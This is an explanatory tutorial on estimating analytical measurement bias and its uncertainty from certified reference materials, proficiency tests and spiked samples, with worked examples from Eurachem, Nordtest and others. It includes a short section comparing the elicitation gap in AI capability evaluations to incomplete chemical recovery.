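# Estimating the size and uncertainty of a measurement bias from reference materials and recovery studies

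## What is a measurement bias, and what can it be measured against?

A measurement bias is a persistent tendency of a measurement procedure to give results that are too low or too high. Analytical chemists face this problem constantly, because many of their procedures for measuring how much of a substance a material contains lose some of the substance before it reaches the instrument. To measure a pesticide in apples, for example, an analyst blends the fruit, shakes the pulp with a solvent that dissolves the pesticide, separates the solvent from the pulp and injects the solvent into the instrument. Some of the pesticide stays in the pulp and never reaches the detector.

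*Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (Thompson, Ellison and colleagues, 1999) addresses this kind of analysis. It reports that a substantial proportion of the substance quite commonly remains behind after extraction, so the result falls below the true concentration. If one laboratory corrects for the loss and another does not, the first can report the same fruit as over the legal limit while the second reports it as within the limit.

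### Random error and bias

In an invented example, a batch of apples really contains 0.100 milligrams of the pesticide per kilogram. The laboratory analyses five portions and gets 0.078, 0.083, 0.079, 0.081 and 0.079 mg/kg. The results differ from one another by a few thousandths, and all are well under 0.100.

The scatter and the shortfall are different kinds of error. The *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the reference dictionary of measurement terms from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), distinguishes random from systematic error by how each behaves when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and metrologists generally assume that its average is zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably.

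Averaging reduces random error but not bias. The five results have a standard deviation of 0.002 mg/kg. The standard deviation of a mean is this value divided by the square root of the number of results, which gives 0.0009 mg/kg for five portions and 0.0002 mg/kg for a hundred. The mean of a hundred portions would therefore be more precise, but it would stay near 0.080 mg/kg and still be wrong.

JCGM defines measurement bias as an estimate of a systematic error. Laboratories calculate it as the mean measured value minus a reference value, here 0.080 − 0.100 = −0.020 mg/kg, where the negative sign means the results were low on average. A handful of results can be low by chance, so the procedure may have no bias at all. According to the University of Tartu's *Uncertainty component accounting for systematic effects*, a course text for laboratory chemists, a bias estimate from few measurements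 always contains some random error, which makes the bias look larger than it is.

The line between the two kinds of error also depends on how long the laboratory keeps repeating the measurement. If an analyst makes a calibration solution slightly too strong on Monday, it shifts all of that day's results by the same amount. Over several months of fresh solutions, these shifts vary and look like scatter. For this reason, Eurachem's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026), a guide from a European network of analytical chemistry organisations, separates repeatability (same day, analyst and equipment) from intermediate precision (different days, with changes of analyst, equipment and chemicals). An error that stays constant across days, such as the loss of pesticide that the solvent never dislodges, appears in neither figure. This omission matters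 because, according to *Analytical Bias: the Neglected Component of Measurement Uncertainty* (1997), most of the variation between laboratories comes from something other than the scatter a single laboratory sees when it repeats its own work.

### The quantity, its uncertainty and the recovery

Whether a result is too low depends on what the laboratory meant to measure. JCGM defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", and naming a substance is not enough to specify it. In Eurachem's example, the cholesterol in the blood of a Mr David, the specification has to include the date and time the blood was drawn, because the concentration changes. For the apples, it has to state whether the peel counts, whether the kilogram is of fresh or dried fruit, and whether pesticide chemically bonded to the plant tissue is part of the total. Each choice changes the number that the laboratory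 ought to find, and so changes the bias.

A result also needs a statement of its uncertainty, which describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. Standard uncertainty (u) expresses that spread as a standard deviation. Expanded uncertainty (U) is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor k, usually 2, which gives an interval with about 95% confidence. If a certificate for a reference material reads 0.100 ± 0.008 mg/kg with k = 2, the standard uncertainty is 0.004 mg/kg. Unlike uncertainty, a bias has a direction, and a laboratory that has estimated it can in principle subtract it. The corrected result still has an uncertainty, which includes the uncertainty of the bias estimate.

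Chemists often prefer a ratio to a difference, since extraction tends to lose a fraction of whatever is there. Recovery (R) is the measured amount divided by the reference amount, which for the apples is 0.080/0.100 = 0.80, or 80%. Chemists use the word for two quantities that can differ, and this has caused trouble. In *Use of the terms “recovery” and “apparent recovery” in analytical procedures*, Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend (2002) recommended on behalf of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) that "recovery" should mean only the yield of the extraction step, the share of the pesticide that moves into the solvent. They proposed "apparent recovery" for the final reading from the calibrated instrument divided by the reference value. They listed IUPAC's own 1999 guidelines among the texts in which they could not always tell the two senses apart.

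Yield and apparent recovery can differ, depending on how the laboratory calibrates its instrument. Suppose that extraction yields 80% of the pesticide in a sample. If the laboratory calibrates with pure pesticide in clean solvent, the apparent recovery is also 80%. If it instead calibrates with pesticide-free apples to which it has added known amounts of pesticide, and these lose the same 20% during extraction, the loss cancels. The apparent recovery is then 100% and the reported concentration is correct, although the yield is still 80%. Thorburn Burns and colleagues show that the yield need not be complete for the result to be correct, as long as it is the same for samples and calibration.

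An apparent recovery of 100% on a single reference material does not show that a procedure is free of bias, because two errors can cancel at one concentration. Suppose a procedure recovers 80% of a pesticide, but a contaminant in the solvent always adds 0.020 mg/kg. At a true value of 0.100 mg/kg, the result is 0.080 + 0.020 = 0.100 mg/kg, an apparent recovery of 100%. At 0.050 mg/kg the result is 0.060 mg/kg, or 120%, and at 0.200 mg/kg it is 0.180 mg/kg, or 90%. Detecting this requires reference materials at several concentrations.

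The recommended distinction is not yet fully established. Eurachem still calls the ratio of observed to reference value "recovery", and notes that some authors reserve "apparent recovery" for methods with no sample preparation step that could explain a deviation. In the guides that laboratories use today, "recovery" therefore usually means the measured amount divided by the reference amount, whatever the cause of the difference.

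### Where a reference value comes from

The invented example gave the true concentration in the apples, which a real laboratory does not know. JCGM allows the reference value for a systematic error to be a true value, the measured value of a standard with negligible uncertainty, or a value agreed by convention. In practice, the laboratory compares its result with somebody else's measurement or with an amount it weighed out itself, and both have uncertainties.

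The uncertainty of the reference value limits how precisely a bias can be known. With the certificate above (u = 0.004) and five portions (u = 0.0009 on the mean), the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 0.0041. The bias is then −0.020 ± 0.008 mg/kg at k = 2. Running a hundred portions instead of five would reduce the combined uncertainty only to 0.0040. Errors that the reference shares with the laboratory are worse, because the combined uncertainty does not include them. If the body that certified the material had also left a tenth of the pesticide in the pulp without noticing, the certified value would be 0.090, and the laboratory would calculate a bias of −0.010, half the real one.

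Laboratories usually get a reference value in one of four ways, which the University of Tartu compares.

A **reference procedure** is a better method than the routine one, applied to the same apples. The difference between the two results is the bias for those apples, so the estimate is very reliable. Suitable procedures are usually very hard to find, and routine laboratories seldom use them.

A **certified reference material (CRM)**, such as dried apple powder with a certified pesticide content, comes with a certificate that states the concentration of a substance in the material and the uncertainty of that value. The certified values are generally trustworthy, but few such materials exist. Producers also grind and homogenise them more thoroughly than any real sample, which tends to make a procedure look somewhat better than it is.

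A **spiked sample** is one to which the laboratory has added a known amount of the pesticide. The laboratory can use its own apples, so the matrix (everything in the sample other than the pesticide) matches exactly. However, the added pesticide may not spread through the pulp and bind to it in the same way as the native pesticide already in the fruit.

In a **proficiency test**, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. Most laboratories already take part in these tests, using their everyday procedures. But organisers usually derive the assigned value from the participants' results, so it has a high uncertainty.

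Whichever of these a laboratory chooses, it has to introduce the reference before the step that causes the loss. Thorburn Burns and colleagues note that a spike tests only the steps after it is added. If an analyst adds pesticide to the finished extract, its recovery doesn't indicate how much of the original pesticide stayed in the pulp.

Thompson and colleagues offer a thought experiment as a standard for judging all of these. They imagine a definitive method that is unbiased and has no losses, but costs too much for everyday use. The laboratory runs it beside the routine method on a large set of typical samples, covering every kind of food and every concentration it expects to meet, and divides each routine result by the definitive one. The average ratio is the recovery. The spread of the ratios shows how far a single sample may depart from that average, and sorting them by food or concentration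 shows where the recovery changes. Thompson and colleagues say this would give the recovery and its uncertainty "for any conceivable situation".

The comparison is ideal for three reasons. The pesticide is native, so no one has to assume that an added dose behaves like it. The samples are ones the laboratory really handles, and there are enough of them to show the variation. The reference has no error of its own, but only because the thought experiment stipulates this. A real laboratory would have to show that its candidate for the definitive method leaves no pesticide behind in the pulp, which is the original problem. Each practical source of reference values meets only some of these conditions. A reference procedure comes closest but is rarely available across the whole range of foods. A CRM has a well-founded value but is not a typical sample, while spiking does roughly the reverse, using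 typical samples but giving a less well-founded value. A proficiency test often uses a realistic material but lacks an independent value. Thompson and colleagues conclude that no generally applicable procedure for estimating recovery is free from shortcomings.

### When the procedure defines the quantity

This all assumes that the apples contain a total amount that the procedure can fall short of. Thompson and colleagues call such a method rational. Its measurand is the total concentration of an identifiable substance, which several methods could determine equally well. In an empirical method, the measurand is whatever the prescribed procedure measures, which Eurachem calls an operationally defined measurand. One of Eurachem's examples is chromium in industrial waste. A client may want the total chromium, the chromium that aqua regia (a strong acid mixture) extracts under stated conditions,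 or the chromium that water extracts under a standard method, and each of these is a separate measurand with a different correct value.

An empirical method has no extraction loss to correct, because chromium that stays in the solid is not part of the quantity being measured. Thompson and colleagues therefore set R to 1 and its uncertainty to 0. In an extreme example, the international standard that Eurachem cites for testing leather for aromatic amines requires laboratories to recover more than 20% of one amine that they add to the leather, and more than 70% of another. A recovery just above 20% would be alarming in a rational method, but here it only confirms that the laboratory followed the instructions and is not used to calculate the result.

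Declaring a method empirical does not remove every bias. Laboratories carry out the same instructions slightly differently, and steps the instructions leave open, such as the instrument reading of the finished extract, can still produce errors in a constant direction. The larger problem is that empirical results agree across laboratories only if everyone uses the same protocol, and in many sectors methods keep changing.

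Official pesticide control in the European Union doesn't fit neatly into either category. Laboratories choose their own methods, as for a rational measurand, but the regulator accepts a mean recovery on spiked samples from 70% to 120%. Eurachem points out that two laboratories at the ends of that range will report significantly different results if neither corrects for recovery. For apples containing 0.100 mg/kg of a pesticide, they would report 0.070 mg/kg and 0.120 mg/kg.

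### The guidance

The modern guidance starts with the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) of 1993, which JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) reissued with minor corrections. Under the GUM, an analyst writes an equation that contains every influence on the result. That is hard in chemistry, where the ripeness of a tomato, for example, can affect a pesticide result in ways nobody can model accurately. Eurachem adapted the approach to chemistry in a 1995 guide, which it revised with the international body CITAC in 2000. Eurachem's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Analytical Measurement* (2012), known as QUAM, revised the guide again. IUPAC published its recovery guidelines in 1999.

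In 2003 Nordtest, a Nordic organisation for test methods, published a simpler handbook for environmental laboratories, the report TR 537, which uses quality-control data they already collect. The fourth edition is Nordtest (2017). The same approach became an international standard, ISO 11352, with ISO's *Water quality* (2012), which ISO's *Water quality* (2025) has replaced. The Eurachem/CITAC guide of 2026 (MUPR) is for cases where the simpler treatment gives values or uncertainties that are not good enough. The guides differ mainly on what to do with a bias once a laboratory has found one.

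### The elicitation gap

Evaluations of AI models can similarly underestimate what they measure. A model's score on a set of tasks depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, scaffolding, computation or fine-tuning that the evaluator uses to bring out what the model can do. (Scaffolding, or a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting.) *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, presents good elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation obtained and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation.

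If an evaluation records 40% and the same model could reach 55% with better tools, the bias is −15 percentage points. Apart from luck in a single run, the bias cannot be positive, because the reference is defined as the best score the model could reach. A weak harness fails to draw out some of the model's ability, as a weak solvent leaves some pesticide in the pulp, and neither adds any. For the same reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own capability evaluation as a lower bound, which outsiders with a better harness or more computation can exceed.

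The total error of an evaluation can have either sign, even though the elicitation gap can have only one, because other errors can make scores too high. A contaminated solvent can raise a chemical result, and data contamination, where test questions have ended up in the training data, can raise an AI score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists data contamination among the limitations of evaluations that can overstate practical performance.

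The difference between rational and empirical methods also applies to AI evaluations. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), an evaluation result depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and a change in any of the last four can change the result even if the model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a test configuration. On this view, "40% with this harness and this budget" is an empirical result and has no elicitation gap, just as a measurement of extractable chromium has no extraction loss. The gap arises when someone takes the 40% to be what the model can do. That is a claim about a total, and checking it requires a reference value from outside the evaluation.

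## How does a certified reference material show the size of a bias?

A laboratory can estimate its bias by analysing a certified reference material with its usual procedure, as if it were a client's sample, and subtracting the certified value from the mean result. How far the laboratory can trust this difference depends on the uncertainties of both the mean and the certified value.

### The experiment

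*Interpretation of measurement results on CETEM certified reference materials* (Goes, 2023) uses a reference bauxite, an aluminium ore, to show how a laboratory checks its bias. CETEM, the Brazilian government's centre for mineral technology, produces the material. Its certified value for available alumina, the aluminium oxide that hot caustic soda dissolves out of the ore, is 59.33 ± 0.53% by mass (k = 2).

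The reference material should be the same kind of material as the laboratory's ordinary samples, and its certificate has to cover the same measurand. A certified value for total alumina would be no use here because some of the aluminium oxide in bauxite is in minerals that the caustic soda leaves intact. Even a perfect procedure for available alumina would therefore appear to read low. Eurachem adds that the reference value's standard uncertainty should typically be below a third or a fifth of the largest uncertainty that the laboratory can accept in its own results.

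With k = 2, the standard uncertainty of the bauxite's certified value is 0.53/2 = 0.265. Some certificates need a divisor other than the coverage factor. Linsinger (2010) explains, in a note for users of European reference materials, that the ± figure is sometimes a 95% confidence interval for the mean of several laboratories' means. The divisor is then Student's t, which replaces 2 when a standard deviation is calculated from few values. For six laboratories t is 2.57, so dividing by 2 would make the standard uncertainty nearly 30% too large.

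The laboratory in Goes's example analysed the bauxite once on each of six days and got 60.10, 59.40, 59.60, 59.44, 59.80 and 59.35%. The mean is 59.62% and the standard deviation is 0.289 percentage points. The estimated bias is the mean minus the certified value, which is +0.29 percentage points.

Spreading the work over six days is important because a faulty solution shifts every result until the laboratory makes a fresh one. The University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* gives the example of a titrant that a laboratory makes every week. An analyst adds this solution in measured amounts to obtain the result. If the laboratory ran all its analyses with one batch, it would mistake that batch's error for a bias of the procedure.

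Eurachem gives a formula for the effect. If a laboratory runs n analyses on each of p days, the standard deviation of the overall mean is

√( s_r²/(np) + s_b²/p )

where s_r is the scatter within a day and s_b is the standard deviation of the shifts from day to day. Goes does not split the scatter of the bauxite results in this way, but suppose that s_r is 0.15 and s_b is 0.247, which together make up the observed 0.289. One analysis on each of six days then gives a mean with a standard deviation of 0.118. Six analyses on a single day give 0.254, and sixty on a single day still give 0.248, because the day's shift affects all of them equally. The laboratory that does everything in one day would not notice the problem either. It would see only the scatter within the day and calculate 0.15/√6, or about 0.06.

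Six results also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With s = 0.289 from six results, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.18 to 0.71. Eurachem therefore recommends calculating s from the replicates only when there are at least ten. With fewer, the laboratory should take s from its longer record of the procedure's precision at that concentration.

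### Why more replicates help only up to a point

As with the apples, the uncertainty of the estimated bias combines the scatter of the laboratory's own mean, s/√n, with the standard uncertainty of the certified value. For the bauxite these are 0.118 and 0.265:

u = √(0.118² + 0.265²) = 0.290

With k = 2 the bias is +0.29 ± 0.58 percentage points. The interval includes zero, and Goes concludes that the mean does not differ significantly from the certified value.

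The certificate supplies more than four fifths of the variance here. If the scatter stayed at 0.289, further days would have the following effect.

| Days, with one analysis each | Scatter of the mean (s/√n) | Standard uncertainty of the bias | Smallest bias the laboratory could call significant (2u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.392 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.118 | 0.290 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.059 | 0.271 | 0.54 |
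| 100 | 0.029 | 0.267 | 0.53 |

Measuring on six days instead of one is worth the effort, but another 94 days would barely reduce the standard uncertainty of the bias, because any error in the certified value is the same in every comparison. A bauxite with half the certificate uncertainty would give a standard uncertainty of 0.177 after six days, lower than the present material would give after a hundred.

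### Combining several reference materials

A second material, with its own certificate, brings a second and partly independent error in the reference value, and these errors can average out. Eurachem does the calculation with recoveries, on the assumption that the bias is proportional to concentration. For N reference materials, the mean recovery (equation 8 in the guide) is

R̄ = (1/N) × Σ (c̄ᵢ/Cᵢ)

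where c̄ᵢ is the laboratory's mean result for material i and Cᵢ is the reference value. The standard uncertainty of the mean recovery (equation 9) is

u(R̄) = (1/N) × √ Σ { (c̄ᵢ/Cᵢ)² × [ (s(cᵢ)/(c̄ᵢ√nᵢ))² + (u(Cᵢ)/Cᵢ)² ] }

The square brackets in the formula hold the same two components as before, the scatter of the mean and the uncertainty of the reference value, each as a fraction of the value it belongs to. Multiplying their sum by the squared recovery gives the variance of that material's recovery. The formula then adds the variances, takes the square root and divides by N, as for any average of independent quantities.

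Eurachem's worked example concerns orthophosphate, a form of phosphorus, in fresh water. The laboratory has two CRMs and one sample left over from a proficiency test.

| Material | Reference value (mg/L, k = 2) | Mean result (mg/L) | s (mg/L) | n | Recovery | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CRM | 2.24 ± 0.10 | 2.31 | 0.11 | 12 | 1.031 | 0.00073 |
| Second CRM | 1.000 ± 0.050 | 1.032 | 0.090 | 10 | 1.032 | 0.00148 |
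| Proficiency-test sample | 1.77 ± 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.01015 |

For the first CRM, the relative standard deviation of the mean is 0.11/(2.31 × √12) = 0.0137 and the relative uncertainty of the certified value is 0.05/2.24 = 0.0223. Their squares add up to 0.000687, and multiplying by 1.031² gives the 0.00073 in the table. Because the laboratory analysed the proficiency-test sample only once, the s of 0.14 mg/L comes from its past results with this procedure, which have a relative standard deviation of 8% at such concentrations.

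The mean of the three recoveries is 1.008. The variances add up to 0.01236, so u(R̄) = √0.01236/3 = 0.037. On average the laboratory finds 100.8% of the orthophosphate, with an expanded uncertainty of about 7.4 percentage points.

The proficiency-test sample supplies 0.01015 of the 0.01236, or 82% of the summed variance. Both of its components are large. A single analysis leaves the 8% scatter unreduced, and the assigned value has a standard uncertainty of 6.5%, against 2.2% and 2.5% for the CRMs. Without this sample, the calculation gives

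R̄ = (1.031 + 1.032)/2 = 1.032

u(R̄) = √(0.00073 + 0.00148)/2 = 0.023

So the laboratory knows its recovery better from two materials than from three. Adding the third also changes the estimate. The procedure read about 3% high on both CRMs and 4% low on the proficiency-test sample, and the plain average weights the poor measurement equally with the two good ones. The average recovery of 1.008 is close to 1 largely because the high and low results offset each other.

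However, leaving out an awkward result is a bad habit, and there are better remedies. Eurachem allows a weighted mean when the uncertainties differ significantly. If the laboratory weights each recovery by the inverse of its variance, the proficiency-test sample gets just under 5% of the weight, and the mean recovery is 1.028 with a standard uncertainty of 0.022, which is slightly better than discarding the sample. Analysing the sample ten times instead of once would help less. The unweighted uncertainty would fall from 0.037 to 0.027 and could not go much lower, because the assigned value is so uncertain.

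Equation 9 also holds only if the materials are independent, and they may not be. If one producer certified both CRMs against the same calibration standard, an error in that standard would shift both certified values in the same direction. In the extreme case, where the certified values share their entire error, the uncertainty from the two CRMs would be 0.029 instead of 0.023.

For a single analysis of river water, the laboratory combines the uncertainty of the recovery with the procedure's 8% scatter. The total relative standard uncertainty is 8.8% with all three materials and 8.3% with the CRMs alone, a difference that few clients would notice. The choice of materials would matter more to a laboratory that averages many analyses of each sample, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the uncertainty of the recovery.

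### Testing whether the bias is significant

The laboratory now has to decide whether a mean recovery of 1.008, or 1.032, differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. Eurachem's test (equation 13) compares the deviation with its standard uncertainty:

|1 − R̄| / u(R̄) ≤ t

Here t is Student's t for 95% confidence, and with more than ten recovery tests the laboratory can use 2. The ratio is 0.008/0.037, or about 0.2, for all three orthophosphate materials and 0.032/0.023, or about 1.3, for the two CRMs. Both ratios are below 2, so the laboratory may take the recovery as 1 and leave its results uncorrected, but it still includes u(R̄) in its reported uncertainty.

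The recovery for the apples in the previous section fails the test. It was 0.80, with a standard uncertainty of 0.033 from equation 9, so it differs from 1 by about 6 times its uncertainty. That is far above 2.78, the value of t for five portions, and too large to be due to chance. Eurachem's usual approach is then to divide each result by the mean recovery, which corrects a reading of 0.060 mg/kg to 0.075 mg/kg. This makes sense only if recovery from the reference material is representative of recovery from the laboratory's samples. The laboratory can instead change the method to remove the loss, or report the recovery separately and let the client make the correction.

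Passing the test does not show that the bias is zero. With u(R̄) = 0.037 and k = 2, any mean recovery between 0.926 and 1.074 (1 − ku to 1 + ku) passes, and within that range the laboratory cannot distinguish a biased procedure from an unbiased one. If the real recovery were 1.05 and errors were normally distributed, the laboratory would detect the bias only about one time in four with all three materials, and slightly more than half the time with the two CRMs.

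Unfortunately, this makes a poor experiment easier to pass than a good one. A laboratory that analyses a reference material only once, and chooses one whose reference value has a large uncertainty, will get a large u(R̄) and rarely find a significant bias. The orthophosphate example shows a mild form of this, since adding the material with the least certain value lowered the ratio from 1.3 to 0.2 although neither CRM had changed.

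To show that its bias is small, a laboratory must compare the whole interval with a limit. For the three materials, the interval is 1.008 ± 0.074, or 0.934 to 1.082. If the client can tolerate a bias of 10%, the whole interval is within the limit and the procedure is good enough. If the client can tolerate only 5%, the result is inconclusive, even though the procedure passed the significance test.

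Conversely, a very precise experiment can detect a significant bias that is too small to matter. Suppose that a procedure has a scatter of 2% and reads 0.5% high. A laboratory analyses a reference material a hundred times, which reduces the scatter of the mean to 0.2%, and the certified value has a standard uncertainty of 0.1%. The bias is significant because it is 2.2 times the combined uncertainty of 0.22%. However, a routine result already has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and a further 0.5% would raise this only to 2.06%. Eurachem lets laboratories skip the correction when the deviation is negligible compared with the combined uncertainty of the result.

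### Nordtest's bias term

The Nordtest method uses the same data but includes any uncorrected bias in the uncertainty, as a component called u(bias). A laboratory should still remove the causes of a bias if it can. AQS BW's *Estimation according to NORDTEST*, a guide on the University of Stuttgart's website, also recommends correcting results for a bias that is significant and based on reliable data, such as data from a CRM.

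For one CRM the formula is

u(bias) = √( bias² + (s_bias/√n)² + u(Cref)² )

where s_bias is the standard deviation of the repeated analyses, n is their number and u(Cref) is the standard uncertainty of the certified value. All of these are percentages. The second and third terms are the familiar scatter of the mean and uncertainty of the certificate. The first is the bias itself, which enters as if it were one more standard uncertainty.

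Koch (2010), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, a set of teaching slides, works through an example with a certified value of 11.5 ± 0.5. The ± figure is a 95% confidence interval, which Koch divides by 1.96 and converts to a relative standard uncertainty of 2.21%. The laboratory should analyse the material in at least five separate series. In the example it does so twelve times and gets a mean of 11.9 with a standard deviation of 2.2%. The bias is

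100 × (11.9 − 11.5)/11.5 = 3.48%

and the bias component is

u(bias) = √( 3.48² + (2.2/√12)² + 2.21² ) = √(12.1 + 0.4 + 4.9) = 4.2%

The bias accounts for 70% of the total under the square root, and the scatter of the mean accounts for about 2%. Even unlimited replicates would lower u(bias) only to 4.1%.

This bias would not have been significant. Its uncertainty, from the scatter and the certificate, is √(0.4 + 4.9) = 2.3%, so the bias is only 1.5 times its uncertainty. Nordtest's formula has no significance threshold and includes the full 3.48% whether or not the bias might be due to chance. A certificate with a large uncertainty would make a significance test easier to pass, but in Nordtest's formula it increases u(bias).

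The formula inflates the uncertainty even when a procedure has no bias. With this certificate and this scatter, an unbiased procedure would typically show a difference of about 2.3% by chance. The formula combines that difference with the scatter and certificate uncertainty that caused it, so it counts the same uncertainty twice and gives a typical u(bias) of about 3.3%. Eurachem describes this general way of treating an uncorrected bias as conservative, meaning that it produces a large uncertainty.

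With several CRMs, the laboratory replaces the single bias with the root mean square of all of them:

RMSbias = √( Σ biasᵢ²/N )

u(bias) = √( RMSbias² + u(Cref)² )

where u(Cref) is now the average for the materials. The separate term for the scatter disappears, since random error in each mean has already affected the individual biases. Koch adds two more CRMs to the example, with biases of −0.9% and 2.4%:

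RMSbias = √( (3.48² + 0.9² + 2.4²)/3 ) = 2.5%

The average certificate uncertainty is 1.9%, so u(bias) = √(2.5² + 1.9²) = 3.1%.

The ordinary mean of the three biases is +1.7%, because the −0.9% offsets part of the positive values. RMSbias squares each bias, so every bias adds to the total whether the procedure read high or low. This prevents a laboratory with errors of +10% and −10% on two materials from claiming a bias of zero. Unlike the uncertainty of a mean recovery, RMSbias doesn't shrink as the number of materials grows, because it describes the typical size of the bias on one material.

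However, RMSbias does not show the direction of the bias. Its square equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the individual biases around that mean. In Koch's example this is 2.8 + 3.5, or roughly 6.2 before rounding, so a little under half comes from a shared tendency to read high and the rest from differences between the materials. The RMSbias of 2.5% does not show this split. A procedure that reads 2.5% low on every material has the same RMSbias as one that reads 2.5% high on half of them and 2.5% low on the others. Dividing by 0.975 would correct the first procedure's results, but no single correction would help the second. To distinguish these cases, a laboratory has to keep the signed bias for each material as well as the RMSbias.

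## What does adding a known amount to a sample show, and what does it miss?

Because suitable certified reference materials are scarce, laboratories often create their own reference value by spiking a sample with the pure substance. They know the added amount very precisely, but the measured recovery is that of the added substance, which may not behave like the analyte already in the sample.

### Spiking a blank sample

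The simpler design starts with a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance. For the pesticide in apples, this could be fruit from an unsprayed orchard. The analyst weighs out 10 g of pulp and adds 0.1 mL of a solution containing 10 micrograms of pesticide per millilitre. This adds 1 microgram to 10 g of pulp, a concentration of 0.100 mg/kg. If the procedure then gives 0.080 mg/kg, the recovery is 0.80.

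Eurachem treats results from spiked blanks like results from a CRM, using the added concentration in place of the certified one. The laboratory needs evidence that the blank contains no detectable analyte, and the spike has to be above the limit of quantification, the lowest concentration that the procedure can measure reliably.

The calculated uncertainty of a recovery can easily be smaller with a spike than with a CRM. Suppose that weighing and pipetting give the added concentration a standard uncertainty of 1%, and that the results for five spiked portions have a standard deviation of 0.002 mg/kg, as in the earlier apple example. The recovery of 0.80 then has a standard uncertainty of 0.012. It was 0.033 with the invented apple certificate, whose value had a standard uncertainty of 4%.

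### Spiking a sample that already contains the substance

Often there is no blank. A laboratory that measures orthophosphate in rivers, for instance, may find some in every sample it collects. It can still analyse a sample before and after spiking and take the difference as the recovered part of the addition. Eurachem's equation 10 gives the mean recovery for N samples:

R̄ = (1/N) × Σ (c̄ᵢ − c̄₀ᵢ)/c₊ᵢ

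where c̄₀ᵢ is the mean result for sample i before spiking, c̄ᵢ is the mean result after spiking and c₊ᵢ is the added concentration. Equation 11 gives its standard uncertainty:

u(R̄) = (1/N) × √ Σ { ((c̄ᵢ − c̄₀ᵢ)/c₊ᵢ)² × [ (s²(cᵢ)/nᵢ + s²(c₀ᵢ)/mᵢ)/(c̄ᵢ − c̄₀ᵢ)² + (u(c₊ᵢ)/c₊ᵢ)² ] }

Here s(c₀ᵢ) and s(cᵢ) are the standard deviations of the results before and after spiking, mᵢ and nᵢ are the numbers of analyses, and u(c₊ᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of the added concentration. The expression has the same structure as the one for CRMs, except that it includes the scatter of two means instead of one.

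Eurachem's worked example uses two river water samples with native orthophosphate.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before spiking (µg/L) | 35.21 | 55.14 |
| Standard deviation and number of analyses | 1.054 (16) | 1.802 (1) |
| Mean after spiking (µg/L) | 66.30 | 64.02 |
| Standard deviation and number of analyses | 1.405 (16) | 1.934 (5) |
| Difference (µg/L) | 31.09 | 8.88 |
| Added concentration and its standard uncertainty (µg/L) | 30.00 (0.10) | 10.000 (0.040) |
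| Recovery | 1.036 | 0.888 |
| Variance of the recovery | 0.00023 | 0.03997 |

For sample A, the variances of the two means add up to 1.405²/16 + 1.054²/16 = 0.193. Dividing by 31.09² gives 0.000199, and the uncertainty of the added amount contributes another (0.10/30.00)² = 0.000011. Multiplying the sum of these two terms by 1.036² gives the variance in the table. The same steps for sample B give a variance more than 170 times as large.

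The mean recovery is (1.036 + 0.888)/2 = 0.962, or 96.2%, and its standard uncertainty is √(0.00023 + 0.03997)/2 = 0.100, or 10.0%. Sample A alone gives 103.6% with a standard uncertainty of 1.5%.

Including sample B therefore reverses the apparent direction of the bias as well as widening the uncertainty. Sample A, the one precise measurement, suggests that the procedure reads 3.6% high. Its recovery differs from 1 by 2.4 times its uncertainty, which is significant. The mean of both samples, 96.2%, suggests that the procedure reads slightly low, but it differs from 1 by only 0.4 times its uncertainty, so the laboratory would conclude that it had no bias to correct.

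### How large the spike should be

The recovery estimate for sample B is unreliable because the spike is small relative to the native amount. The laboratory added 10 µg/L to water that already contained about 55 µg/L, and each analysis had a standard deviation of nearly 2 µg/L. The added amount had an uncertainty of only 0.4%, but the laboratory had to measure it as the difference between two large, noisy results.

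Multiplying out equation 11 shows how this works. For one sample, and leaving aside the small uncertainty of the added amount, it reduces to

u(R) = √( s²(c)/n + s²(c₀)/m ) / c₊

The noise in the numerator comes from the whole concentration, native plus added, but the laboratory divides it by the added concentration alone. Suppose the procedure scatters by 3% at every concentration and recovers everything, and the laboratory analyses the sample once before spiking and once after. The uncertainty then depends on the size of the spike as follows.

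| Spike as a multiple of the native amount | Standard uncertainty of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% |

Thompson and colleagues advise that when the native amount is appreciable, the spike should be at least as large. The figures support this. The uncertainty rises steeply with smaller spikes, while larger ones soon bring little improvement because the uncertainty can't fall below the 3% scatter of a single analysis. A very large spike also tests the procedure at a concentration far from that of the real samples, where recovery may differ. In standard addition, an analyst spikes the client's own sample and uses the response to calculate how much it originally contained. The European Commission's *Analytical quality control and method validation procedures for pesticide residues analysis* similarly advises adding an amount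 close to that already present, so the analyst needs a rough first result before choosing the spike.

A larger spike reduces the uncertainty of a recovery more effectively than extra replicates do. Analysing sample B sixteen times before spiking and sixteen times after would have reduced the uncertainty of its recovery from 20% to 6.6%. Doubling the native concentration with a spike of 55 µg/L would have reduced it to about 4% with the original six analyses, if the relative scatter stayed the same. Eurachem says the spike should not noticeably dilute the sample, because the recovery would not then be typical of undiluted samples. The analyst therefore needs a small volume of a concentrated solution.

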